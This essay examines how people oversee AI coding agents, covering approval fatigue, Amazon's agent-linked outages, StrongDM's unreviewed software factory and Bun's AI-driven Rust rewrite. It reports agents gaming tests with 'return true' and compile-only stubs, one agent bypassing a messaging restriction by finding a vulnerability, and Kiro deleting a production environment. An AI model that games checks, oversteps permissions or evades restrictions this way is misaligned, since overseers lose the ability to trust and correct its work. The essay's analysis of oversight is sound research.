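Lyu and colleagues call the result comprehension debt, meaning code that a team accepts before its developers can explain, change and maintain it safely. It is a form of cognitive debt that people take on knowingly. One interviewee was sure the AI-generated code contained a landmine, but felt they had no choice but to keep moving. Another said the trouble comes later, when you want to restructure the code and have no way to begin.

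When such code fails, some developers ask an agent to find the cause and repair it, then run regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. This keeps the software running, but the team learns little from the repair and will need the agent again for the next bug. Regression tests also can't catch a fault in behaviour that nobody thought to test. Only 53.9 percent of survey respondents rated handing bugs back to an agent as effective, the lowest figure for any of the twelve practices in the study.

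Most of the interviewees work for large technology companies, and all of them build or ship agents. They probably generate more code than most teams, and they may be more willing to trust it.

### When goal, plan and execution come apart

A correct result can hide a faulty method. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, describes an example from a computational biology laboratory where researchers test whether coding agents can do ordinary scientific work in a way that scientists would accept. Passi also worked on the Microsoft interviews, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

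In one task, an agent had to use data from videos of fruit flies to compare their speed with a small light on and off. The laboratory's method is to average the data for each fly and then average those figures across the group. The agent instead treated a single fly with plenty of labelled data as the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team found the mistake only when they went through the agent's steps.

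Passi and Singh attribute such failures to what they call the goal-plan-execution gap. A person states a goal, such as comparing the speeds. The AI model turns the goal into a plan, filling in whatever the person left out, then carries out the plan with tools and data, often changing course when something doesn't work. The work can drift from the goal at either step, and a person who sees only the goal and the final number can't tell. Fortune (2026) reports a similar finding from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. Agents that reason for a long time without checking their surroundings form false assumptions about the state of the system, then issue commands based on them.

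The laboratory's lead researcher described another error that is easy to miss. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label is one video frame away from the movement it describes. The program still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible.

Reading a full record of the run is rarely practical. In one study that Passi and Singh cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer a single question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The lead researcher on the fly project instead looked at a plot of the fly's left and right legs. The legs should alternate when a fly walks, so if the plotted lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong. This check is quick and useful, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it, and it wouldn't reveal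 labels that are one frame off.

Passi and Singh argue that supervisors can step in effectively only if they know the system's limits, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Companies that build agents tend to provide ways to step in, such as a pause button or an approval prompt, because these are easier to make than a usable account of what the agent has done. Passi and Singh call oversight nominal when people have a pause button but can't tell when to press it. They warn that such oversight can turn users into "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

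### How approval becomes a habit

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. At first, a developer reads each request. Nearly all of them are harmless, so reading rarely changes the answer, and the agent sits idle while the developer reads. After a few days, the developer starts approving requests after a glance. Nothing bad happens, so a glance seems sufficient, and soon the developer doesn't read the requests at all. A dangerous request can then get approved because it looks much like the hundreds before it.

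The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, rejects the idea that human approval is the gold standard for controlling agents. He told The Register, a technology news site, that approval falls short because people who make the same decision over and over soon stop paying attention. The Next Web links the problem to alarm fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings as they get more of them, and to the normalisation of deviance, in which skipping a safeguard comes to seem normal because it has done no harm so far.

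Better agents may make this worse, because people grow complacent with a system that is usually right, as Passi and Singh point out. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and a developer answers fifty a day, the developer will meet a dangerous one about once every twenty working days. Approving the requests in between without reading them will have saved time and caused no harm.

Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, relays figures that Anthropic published for its coding agent, Claude Code. Users approve 97 percent of permission requests. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since that many may well be harmless. But human review caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89 percent.

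Unless presents these figures as an admission against Anthropic's commercial interest. However, Anthropic published them while making automatic mode the default in Claude Code, so it had a reason to show that asking people works badly. Readers also need the number of false alarms to judge a catch rate, because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Still, 13.6 percent is low enough to make asking people about every command hard to defend.

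AWS gives its customers similar advice in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, which warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. It recommends pausing agents only for high-risk operations and giving the reviewer enough context to decide.

### What Amazon required after its outages

Amazon added human checks after several failures, though accounts of what it added conflict. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a tool that customers use to calculate costs. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes a Financial Times report that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon says that misconfigured access controls can cause such incidents with any developer tool. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to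 production (live) systems.

In March 2026, Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in one week. NDTV, summarising a Business Insider report based on internal documents, describes two of that month's outages. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times and Amazon lost 120,000 orders. Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed to that outage. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after somebody deployed a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

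The Financial Times then reported on a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, which called for more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Many people took this to be Amazon's new policy, but Amazon denies requiring such sign-off (Rogelberg, *‘Proceed with caution’*, 2026). Amazon also says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. But the Financial Times saw two versions of the meeting document, and the earlier one listed AI-assisted changes as a factor (Roytburg, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, 2026).

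The evidence is firmer for a rule about critical systems. Business Insider and CNBC both cited internal documents in which Treadwell announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the retail site. NDTV described this as a 90-day reset on about 335 systems whose failure directly affects customers. Engineers had to get two people to review their work, record and approve each change in an internal tool, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules. The reset seems to have applied whether or not AI had helped with the change, which may be how Amazon can say it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

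A second reviewer doubles the reading, and by then Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in four months. Each reviewer may also assume that the other has read the change properly. Neither would necessarily have helped the engineer with the outdated wiki, whose mistake began with advice rather than with code. By October, Amazon's engineering leaders had revised the role guideline for developers. Its main point, according to Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, is that the outcome of the work matters more than the tools.

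### The case for reading every change

Some developers think that if people can't read everything agents write, agents should write less. They would keep changes small, expect authors to explain what they submit, and accept slower output.

Small changes are easier to judge. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study gives an agent a single function at a time, after deciding the inputs, the expected output and its format. The agent then has few decisions to make, so its plan and execution have fewer chances to depart from the goal.

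Requiring an explanation returns the work of checking a change to the person who started it. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees complained that authors who should check their own agents' code now leave this to the reviewers. If the engineer at the online shop had known that a colleague would ask about the thirty-second wait, they would have had to find out the reason for it before submitting the change. Being able to explain the code is also a better test than having read it. The developer who shipped a feature in Go had read all of the code but could not judge whether it was good Go.

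A team that insists on reading everything can merge code only as fast as its reviewers read, but it may lose less than it seems by holding agents back. Orosz reports that Uber's heaviest AI users submit 52 percent more pull requests than other developers, but that Uber didn't mention product quality in its account of this. Dax Raad, who created the coding agent OpenCode, warned his team that agents lower the standard for what ships, discourage people from tidying up code and don't make teams faster. Lukasz Olejnik, a security consultant whom Rogelberg interviewed, accepts that every company will deploy AI but objects to "speed for its own sake".

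However, Orosz's best example of falling quality supports a different kind of check, which is to use the product. For a time, Anthropic's Claude website deleted whatever paying customers typed before the page finished loading. Anthropic fixed this within three days of Orosz's public complaint. A careful code reviewer might have spotted the fault, but anyone who started typing while the page loaded would have found it in seconds.

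### The case for reading selectively

The opposing view rests on the fact that reviewers never read everything. Even the experienced developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study skim and rely on tests, so a rule that requires full reading may only produce more rubber-stamp approvals. One of those developers would treat the code as a black box, provided people reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them. StrongDM, a software company, has gone further and abolished human code review.

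A more moderate proposal is to read code closely where mistakes spread or can't be undone. Mistakes spread through interfaces, the agreed forms in which parts of a system exchange information. An agent can later rewrite a clumsy function inside the shop's payments module without affecting anything else, but if the module sends order totals to the warehouse system in the wrong currency, every part that uses those totals will be wrong too. Irreversible actions include deleting data, charging customers and sending them messages. Under this rule, an agent would need approval before deleting and recreating an environment, as Kiro did.

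For this to work, software has to enforce the stop, because written instructions to an agent aren't enough. Agents can get around even technical restrictions. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and bypassed a restriction on broadcasting messages. Lyu and colleagues recommend limited permissions, sandboxes and explicit human authorisation for high-risk actions, an approach that 80.8 percent of survey respondents rated as effective.

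At Anthropic, Claude writes roughly 90 percent of the Claude Code team's code, and the team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) explains that changes pass through layers of automated checks and AI review, and that whether they need human approval depends on the risk. The team hopes to spend less time on manual review without causing more faults or outages.

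The weak point is deciding in advance what counts as risky. A reviewer who concentrates on interfaces would have a fair chance of catching the one-frame error, because it arises where data passes from one program to another. The agent that used one fly to represent the whole group made its mistake inside an ordinary calculation, where such a reviewer wouldn't look. Duplicated and tangled code also builds up in the parts that nobody reads, which makes it harder to predict what a change at an interface will do.

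A team can test its judgement by reading a random sample of the changes it classed as low-risk. If all fifty changes in a sample are harmless, the share of harmful ones among all low-risk changes could still be as high as about 6 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). On a project that merges a thousand low-risk changes a month, that could mean up to about sixty harmful ones. The estimate is valid only if the reviewer understands the system well enough to recognise a harmful change.

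## StrongDM: judging software by its behaviour without reading the code

Checking even a sample of agents' code takes a reviewer who understands the system. A team at StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can get into a company's servers, databases and other systems, decided to read none of its agents' code. StrongDM set up the three-person AI team in July 2025 with Jay Taylor, Navan Chauhan (who had come straight from college) and Justin McCarthy, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the team's two rules, which are that people must not write the code or review it.

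McCarthy traces the experiment to late 2024. Before then, he writes, an AI model that worked on a program for long enough accumulated mistakes until the program collapsed. After an October 2024 update to Anthropic's Claude 3.5, long runs began to make programs more correct instead. The team calls its set-up a software factory, and McCarthy suggests that a factory spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room for improvement. The programmer Simon Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, calculates that this is about $20,000 a month per engineer. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, says the approach would interest him far less at that price.

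### Why ordinary tests weren't enough

The agents made little progress until the team gave them tests, and then they started taking shortcuts. One was "return true", a line of code that makes a function return "true" whatever its input. A test that checks whether an authorised employee can open the payroll database would pass even if the function let everybody in, which is about the worst fault access-control software can have.

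Writing more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this if the agents can edit them. McCarthy points out that an agent can rewrite a test stored with the code to match what the code does, or rewrite the code to pass the test trivially. A test suite that predates the agents' work, like the one Bun relied on, is harder to manipulate this way, but new software doesn't have one.

Fixed tests were also too rigid. Much of the software StrongDM was building contained AI models, whose output varies from run to run. A test that requires one exact sentence will reject a good answer that is worded differently.

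### Scenarios, simulated services and AI judges

The team replaced most of this with what it calls scenarios. A scenario describes something a user wants to do, from beginning to end. For example, a new employee in the finance department might ask for access to a budget spreadsheet, get a manager's approval, open that spreadsheet and no others, and lose access on leaving the company. The team often keeps scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set in machine learning, which is data that researchers keep out of training so they can test a model on new examples.

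To run that scenario, the software has to interact with outside services, such as the one that holds employees' logins. StrongDM's agents built simulated copies, which the team calls digital twins, of six of these services: Okta (logins), Jira (task tracking), Slack (messages), Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. According to Willison, the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it build a program that responds in the same way. Taylor later said the team aimed for full compatibility with the most popular client libraries, the ready-made code that programmers use to connect to the real service. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* adds that the team compares each twin with the live service until it stops finding differences in behaviour.

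Twins let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour without hitting the real services' usage limits, and test failures that would be dangerous on a live system. One of Willison's screenshots shows the Slack twin filling with messages from simulated new employees, who introduce themselves and will soon need access to various systems.

An AI model then judges whether each run would have satisfied the user. The satisfaction score is the share of runs that probably would have. If the software goes through 200 scenarios fifteen times each and the judge accepts 2,940 of the 3,000 runs, satisfaction is 98 percent. The 60 rejected runs could be one failure in each of 60 scenarios, or they could be every run of four scenarios, which would be much worse for a customer who needs one of those four.

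Failures go back to the agents, which change the code and try again. StrongDM's *The Principles* describes a loop that continues until the holdout scenarios pass and stay passing. Nobody has to look at the code. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the code to the weights of an AI model, the millions of numbers whose correctness people infer from the model's behaviour without reading them.

### What has happened since February 2026

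Delinea, another security company, completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). McCarthy now runs Diffusion, which helps large companies build their own software factories.

The project has continued, and StrongDM's *Weather Report* (2026), a running list of the AI models the factory uses for each job, was updated on 28 September. But outsiders still have little evidence to judge the project by. McCarthy's account doesn't include satisfaction scores, error rates for the judges or a count of faults that reached customers. The team has released a database for storing agents' conversations, written in about 32,000 lines of code, and a coding agent that consists of three documents describing what to build. It's also unclear how much of StrongDM's main product the factory built.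 Chauhan recalls that when the team gave training sessions, other engineers first asked whether the method would work on the company's main codebase.

That recollection comes from *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (Chauhan, 2026), a guide published in May that describes a less absolute method than the February rules. Chauhan prefers to let obvious changes through automatically and hold "the scary stuff" for a person. Each change should come with the agent's plan, a run that shows the problem, the new code, a run that shows the problem gone, and a note of anything still uncertain. The agent must also be allowed to do nothing, because if asked to fix a bug that doesn't exist, Chauhan warns, it may invent one to fix.

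### What 3,000 clean runs can prove

Suppose the software fails with probability p on each run. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which all n runs would succeed only 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate is probably no higher than 0.1 percent.

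But a clean batch only means that the judge didn't flag anything. If the judge flags a share s of failures, flagged failures occur at a rate of ps, and the bound on p rises to 3/(ns). If it flags half the failures (s = 0.5), the bound doubles to 0.2 percent, or one run in 500.

A team can estimate s by planting failures and counting how many the judge catches. If it catches 50 out of 100, s is probably between 0.4 and 0.6, which puts the bound between 0.17 and 0.25 percent. Planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones, though, and the estimate goes out of date when the judge changes. That could happen without the team doing anything. In June 2026, StrongDM noted that Google had put a newer model behind an existing model name, which switched the model used for two of the factory's jobs.

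The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and fifteen runs of one scenario may not be. If the software either always succeeds at a given scenario or always fails, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to only 200 independent ones. The bound is then 1.5 percent, or 3 percent if the judge notices only half of the failures, and repeating the same scenarios more times won't lower it. More repeats also won't help with a type of failure that the judge never recognises, because s is zero for that type.

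Another difficulty is that StrongDM's loop stops when the scenarios pass. A version whose failure rate is exactly at the bound has a 5 percent chance of passing every run in a batch by luck. If agents submit twenty such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The agents also learn from each failure, so the scenarios gradually stop being holdouts in the machine-learning sense. A team that wants to quote 3/n should keep some scenarios entirely out of the loop and run them only on a version it already intends to release, which takes little time at thousands of runs an hour.

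Neither bound covers situations that the scenarios leave out. In the online shop example, customers may get charged twice if the bank's connection drops during a payment. If no scenario includes a dropped connection, 3,000 clean runs provide no evidence about that failure, and more runs of the same scenarios wouldn't help. If connections drop in 1 percent of real payments and the software always fails when they do, the true failure rate is at least 1 percent, five times the higher bound. To draw any conclusion about real use, the shop also needs to know how much of real use its scenarios represent, which it can't learn from the runs.

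The twins have the same limitation. In *Software factories and the agentic moment*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News about McCarthy's announcement, one commenter argued that if the copy of a service is wrong, the test results will be wrong too. Comparing the twin with the live service reduces this risk only for the behaviour compared, and the live service can change afterwards. Chauhan lists a twin that drifts from the real service among the ways a factory can fail.

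Security software has a further problem because attackers look for situations nobody tested. An attacker may repeatedly trigger a flaw that ordinary users would hit once in ten million runs. The same commenter gave the example of SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a form and the program runs them. The commenter argued that a tester who examines software from outside is unlikely to try this without guidance from someone who understands the code.

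### Holding an outcome review

People can use the figures to keep control only if they examine them regularly and can act on what they find. StrongDM's *Factory* reserves human effort for "intent specification and systems-level correction", but doesn't set out a regular meeting for either. A team could hold regular outcome reviews for this purpose.

At the online shop, four people might be enough. The owner knows the business's goals, and someone from customer support knows what has been annoying customers. An engineer who can change the scenarios and the simulated bank should attend, because many of the problems will be in those two places. The fourth person should not have helped write the scenarios, since people are bad at noticing what they left out.

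Reviewers should look at some of the runs the judge accepted as well as the ones it rejected, because any failures it missed will be among the accepted runs. Checking a random sample of sixty accepted runs takes two hours at two minutes each. If all sixty look right, the share of wrongly accepted runs could still be as high as 5 percent, so the sample is too small to confirm a claim of one failure in 1,000. Reviewers can still use it to see whether the judge's assessments of customer satisfaction resemble their own.

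The sample should also include real payments, refunds and complaints since the last review, because these can reveal situations the scenarios omit. If a customer complains about a double charge and no scenario covers this, the engineer adds one. Reviewers should also see jobs that the agents declined or passed back to a person, because a run of refusals may mean that instructions are unclear or that the agents are avoiding something difficult.

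All of this needs to be checked against something other than the agents' own description of their work. The shop can write down the expected results before anyone sees the actual ones, run the previous release through the same scenarios, and compare the simulated bank's responses with the real bank's records. Chauhan writes, "When an agent tells me 'I fixed it,' I don't believe it." His pair of runs can check an individual repair, provided the agent that wrote the code had no control over the check.

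One named person at the review should be able to block the next release, withdraw the current one or halt the agents without first persuading whoever would miss a deadline. Tools can enforce part of this. Osmani's *Human judgment doesn't leave the software* gives agents a standing instruction to stop if a required check can't run, list the remaining risks and leave the merge to a person. A block outside the agent is stronger. In March, Yubico (2026), which makes physical security keys, announced a system with Delinea that holds up high-consequence steps, such as releasing software to customers, until a particular person signs with their key. If the shop's owner holds the key, they can refuse to sign after a bad review.

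A key won't help if the owner signs out of habit, the way many developers approve agents' permission requests. An owner who signs once a week, after two hours reviewing the evidence, is at least more likely to have a reason to refuse.

### How long a fault lasts

Faults do damage between reviews. Suppose the team holds a review every T days, and each review catches an existing fault with probability d. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time between two reviews, the wait until the next one averages T/2 days. Catching the fault takes 1/d reviews on average, so the first review is followed by an average of 1/d − 1 further intervals of T days. The average delay is therefore T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2) days.

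For weekly reviews that catch a fault half the time, this comes to 7 × (2 − 0.5) = 10.5 days. Other schedules compare as follows:

| Schedule | Chance of catching the fault at each review | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 20% | 4.5 days |
| Weekly | 50% | 10.5 days |
| Weekly | 90% | 4.3 days |
| Every four weeks | 90% | 17.1 days |

A quick daily review that misses four out of five faults does about as well as a very thorough weekly review, and much better than a thorough review every four weeks. This favours frequent reviews over elaborate ones, but only if each review has a fresh chance of catching faults that earlier reviews missed. That may not be true if reviewers look at the same charts every day.

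The average can also mislead when some faults are much easier to see than others. If reviewers always catch half of all faults and never notice the rest, their average catch rate is 50 percent and the formula gives 10.5 days. But they find the visible faults after an average of 3.5 days and never find the others. Even when every fault has the same 50 percent chance of being caught at each weekly review, one in sixteen will survive four reviews.

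Suppose the shop takes 5,000 payments a day, and a fault charges one customer in 500 twice. That rate is just low enough to be consistent with 3,000 clean runs and a judge that misses half of all failures. The fault affects ten customers a day, or about 105 in the ten and a half days before a weekly review catches it. The shop can refund them. A fault that gave strangers access to a customer database for that long would be much harder to put right, so the shop needs something other than a weekly meeting to prevent such faults or stop them within minutes.

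### Supervising outcomes or supervising process

Four years before StrongDM's announcement, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought (2022) argued that people building machine-learning systems should avoid relying on outcomes to supervise them. Outcome-based supervision adjusts the whole system according to how good its final results are, while process-based supervision breaks a task into steps that people can understand and judges whether each step is the right thing to do.

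Stuhlmüller and Byun argue, in part, that good outcome data often doesn't exist. For example, nobody could test the James Webb Space Telescope in space before launching it. Engineers expected it to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and it was built from well-understood modules. Similarly, they say, a programmer trusts an algorithm after working out what each function and line does and how they fit together.

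They also argue that a capable system will eventually game any measure of outcomes. Developers can't fully specify what they want, so they reward whatever scores well. If tampering with the measurement becomes an easier way to raise the score than doing the work, a system under enough pressure to score well will tamper. "Return true" is a small example. Hiding the scenarios prevents that shortcut, but the agents are still working towards a judge's approval rather than a customer's.

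Some experimental evidence supports supervising steps. In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, a model trained on feedback about each step of a mathematical solution judged solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers. OpenAI said it didn't know whether this would carry over to other subjects. Mathematics is a favourable case because each step is short and usually either right or wrong, whereas people can disagree about a design decision in software.

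The best defence of StrongDM's approach is that human attention is scarce. A commenter on Stuhlmüller and Byun's article suggested that people might do better to use their limited supervision to specify the outcome than to design and improve complicated processes. The evidence on code review makes this more persuasive. Developers who skim a change, or accept the agent's plan and assume the agent followed it, aren't usefully supervising the process. They may learn more about the software by spending two hours devising awkward test scenarios than by reading code for that long while tired.

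Varied scenarios can expose a bad process, too. The agent that measured one fruit fly instead of the whole group passed because that fly happened to be typical. On ten other sets of flies, it would probably have failed at least once. But this works only when someone can produce enough variety and the result shows up soon. No batch of scenarios can establish whether access-control software will withstand a method of attack invented next year, or whether anyone will be able to change the code safely by then. For these questions, people have to consider how the software works.

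Stuhlmüller and Byun expected most systems to end up somewhere between the two approaches, and StrongDM's seems to have done so. Chauhan wants to see the agent's plan as well as its results. The September list of models includes Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for security review and architectural critique, which normally involve looking inside the software, though it is still AI that does this, not a person.

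### Who answers for code that nobody read

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, published two days after McCarthy's announcement, objects that no person reviewed the code, wrote the test that approved it or built the replica on which the test ran. Existing law assumes that someone looked at the work. If an access-control system fails because of an error nobody saw, it isn't obvious whether to blame the engineers who designed the factory, the company whose AI model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product.

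The article also raises doubts about whether AI can inspect AI. When one person writes a test for another's code, the test is useful because the two make different mistakes. If similar models write the code and judge it, they may both miss the same thing. StrongDM's list of models partly addresses this problem. In September, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol managed quality testing, while Anthropic's model handled security review and user interface design. Models from different companies probably share fewer blind spots than two copies of one model, though they learn from much of the same public code. Planting the same failures for each model and counting how many they all miss would show how much their blind spots overlap. Two judges that each miss half of the failures would together miss about a quarter if their misses are independent, but half if their blind spots are identical, in which case the second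 judge adds nothing.

On responsibility, the strongest reply is that people made decisions throughout, though not about code. The Stanford article itself says that people design the specifications and curate the scenarios. One Hacker News commenter went further and called the scenarios the real code, which people manage much as they used to manage programs. On this view, someone who chose to release access-control software without a scenario for departing employees is answerable for that choice. Chauhan writes that developers are still "on the hook" for what ships, just "one layer up".

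This would satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, as long as the person one layer up could have known what they were approving. Yubico's key can prove who authorised a release, but not whether they knew which situations the scenarios left out. A signed record of an outcome review would be better evidence, because it could list what the reviewers sampled, which gaps they knew about, how often the judge missed planted failures and why they decided to go ahead. If the software failed in a situation they had listed as untested, a court or a customer could see who had accepted that risk.

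The reply is weaker on what happens after a failure. The greatest fear in the Stanford article is that nobody will know why the software failed or how to fix it, because people will have stopped reading code years earlier. The team can have agents reproduce the failure on the twins and try changes until it stops. This will often be enough, but it only shows that the failure no longer occurs in the team's scenarios. If the cause is a mistaken assumption throughout the program, the agents may patch one symptom after another.

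Customers have no way to tell a well-run factory from a careless one. A vendor could truthfully say that its satisfaction score exceeded its threshold, but no industry standard defines a sufficient score, and the usual contracts still disclaim liability in the same language as when engineers read every line. The Stanford article suggests that a confident vendor might one day offer a warranty based on satisfaction scores, the range of scenarios covered and how closely the twins match the real services. When the article appeared, no vendor had done so and insurers had no category for such software. Investors would see the warranty as a liability the company had taken on voluntarily.

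## Bun: merging a million AI-written lines on the evidence of a test suite

StrongDM's team had to invent its own scenarios because its software was new. Bun was already a working program with tens of thousands of tests when its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude rewrite it in another programming language in May 2026. Those tests gave Sumner an unusually good way to check the new code, since the expected results existed before the agents started writing it.

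Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, the main language of the web, outside a browser. It also installs packages, runs tests and bundles code for release. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Anthropic, whose Claude Code runs on Bun, bought it in December 2025. The main account of the rewrite, Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), discloses that he works for Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5, so a success story was also good publicity for his employer.

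### Why Sumner wanted another language

The old Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must free memory the program no longer needs. If they forget, the program's memory use keeps growing. If they free memory too early, the program may read whatever has replaced the old data, and if they free it twice, the program may crash. This is harder than usual in Bun because JavaScript frees its own memory, so Bun's programmers have to keep track of which memory they must free themselves. Sumner lists 13 bugs from one release, most of them mistakes of this kind.

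Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. Sumner calls strict rules for the Zig code a real alternative, but people would have had to enforce them in code review. He estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year to translate it by hand, with no time for anything else, and says the team would never have done it.

### Three hours of rules and a trial on three files

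Sumner decided to translate everything at once and keep the Rust as close to the Zig as possible. Before translation began, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude wrote up the results as a guide of about 600 lines, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Agents then worked out how long the program needs to keep each piece of data in memory, and other agents challenged their answers. Sumner read both the guide and the agents' written results himself. This was probably the best use of his reading time, because a mistake in either could have spread to hundreds of files.

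He then tried the process on three of Bun's 1,448 Zig files. For each one, an agent wrote the translation, two others checked it against the original and the guide, and a fourth applied their corrections.

About two minutes into the full run, the agents began disrupting each other's work, because they shared one copy of the code and some ran commands that set aside or discard unsaved changes. Sumner had Claude change the agents' instructions to forbid those commands, and later divided the agents among four copies. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

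In the busiest hour the agents saved 695 sets of changes, more than eleven a minute, which was too many for anyone to follow line by line. At first the new code failed to compile, with about 16,000 errors. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that agents worked through them from midnight to late morning while the team got some sleep. Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring workflows, the repeating loops in which agents wrote, reviewed and corrected code. He read their output for problems and, when he found one, changed the loop instead of the code.

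When Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, agents replaced troublesome functions with stubs, which compile but do none of the work. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and both problems stopped within a few hours. If he had repaired the stubs by hand, the agents could have kept writing new ones.

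### Separate AI reviewers

At least two AI reviewers, also Claude, examined each change. Each had its own context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. Reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. During translation, they also compared the new code with the original Zig code. Sumner borrowed the idea from ordinary code review, where the author wants the change merged, so someone else is better placed to judge it.

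In one case, Bun's new code called an outside library to close a pipe, a channel for passing data between programs. The library closes the pipe a moment later and needs its memory until then, but Rust freed that memory as soon as that part of the function ended. The library would then have used memory that no longer belonged to the pipe and tried to free it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer spotted the mistake.

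Sumner gives a few such examples but no totals for what the reviewers caught, missed or wrongly rejected, so it's hard to tell how much they contributed. A reviewer with a fresh context isn't misled by the author's reasoning but can still share the author's blind spots. If two reviewers checked every line, as Sumner reports, both missed every fault that later turned up in the translation.

### The evidence for merging

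The first full runs of the test suite left 972 test files failing. Two days later there were 23, and on 14 May the whole suite passed on all six of the platforms Sumner tested. He gives figures for three of them:

| Platform | Assertions | Tests | Test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux (Debian 13) | 1,386,826 | 60,624 | 4,174 |
| macOS 14 | 1,259,953 | 58,850 | 4,175 |
| Windows 2019 | 1,007,544 | 57,337 | 4,173 |

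Each assertion compares an actual result with an expected one. The Linux run made about 23 assertions per test, and many must overlap, so a million assertions don't amount to a million independent trials.

According to Sumner, the agents did not skip or delete any tests. He also checked by hand that the tests were really running. This mattered because a suite that silently skips half its tests can still report no failures, and these agents had already gotten the code to compile by emptying out functions.

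Sumner read a lot of the Rust side by side with the Zig, but he can't have read most of it. At Kemerer and Paulk's rate of 200 lines an hour, someone reading day and night for 11 days would cover about 53,000 lines, or 5 percent of the 1,009,272 lines the merge added. His decision therefore depended mainly on the tests and on his confidence in the process.

It also helped that merging didn't commit Sumner to a release. On 14 May he felt sure enough of the Rust version to make it the team's working copy, but not to release it to all users. The last Zig version remained the stable release for another three months while he tried the Rust version on a smaller set of users.

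### What the tests missed

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the rewrite. The team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

The clearest example involves an assertion in the program itself, which programmers use to state something that should always be true. Simplified, the original and its translation look like this:

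```
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
```

The line adds a file to the records that Bun's development server uses for hot reloading, which updates a web page while a programmer edits its code. It then checks that the file is in the expected position.

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates the expression in the brackets before calling it, which adds the file every time. In Rust, `debug_assert!` is a macro, which the compiler replaces with other code. In a debug build, which developers use to find faults, the line works as it does in Zig. In a release build, which users get, the compiler drops the whole expression to save time, including the call that adds the file.

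Hot reloading then failed in some projects that used React, a popular library for building web pages. The failure didn't occur in debug builds. To catch it, a test had to use a release build and a React project, and then change a file that the page was already using. Someone comparing the two lines would have needed to know how the languages differ to spot the bug. The safe version calls the function on one line and checks the result on the next.

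Another fault came from an unfinished part of the translation. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and an agent had set the size of its overflow blocks to 64, where the Zig code used 2,048 or more. This cut the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. A comment in the code marked the 64 as a placeholder, so anyone who read it could have known the value was temporary. Some faults were much easier to see, such as a command that printed the name of the package oxfmt as "oxfmtr".

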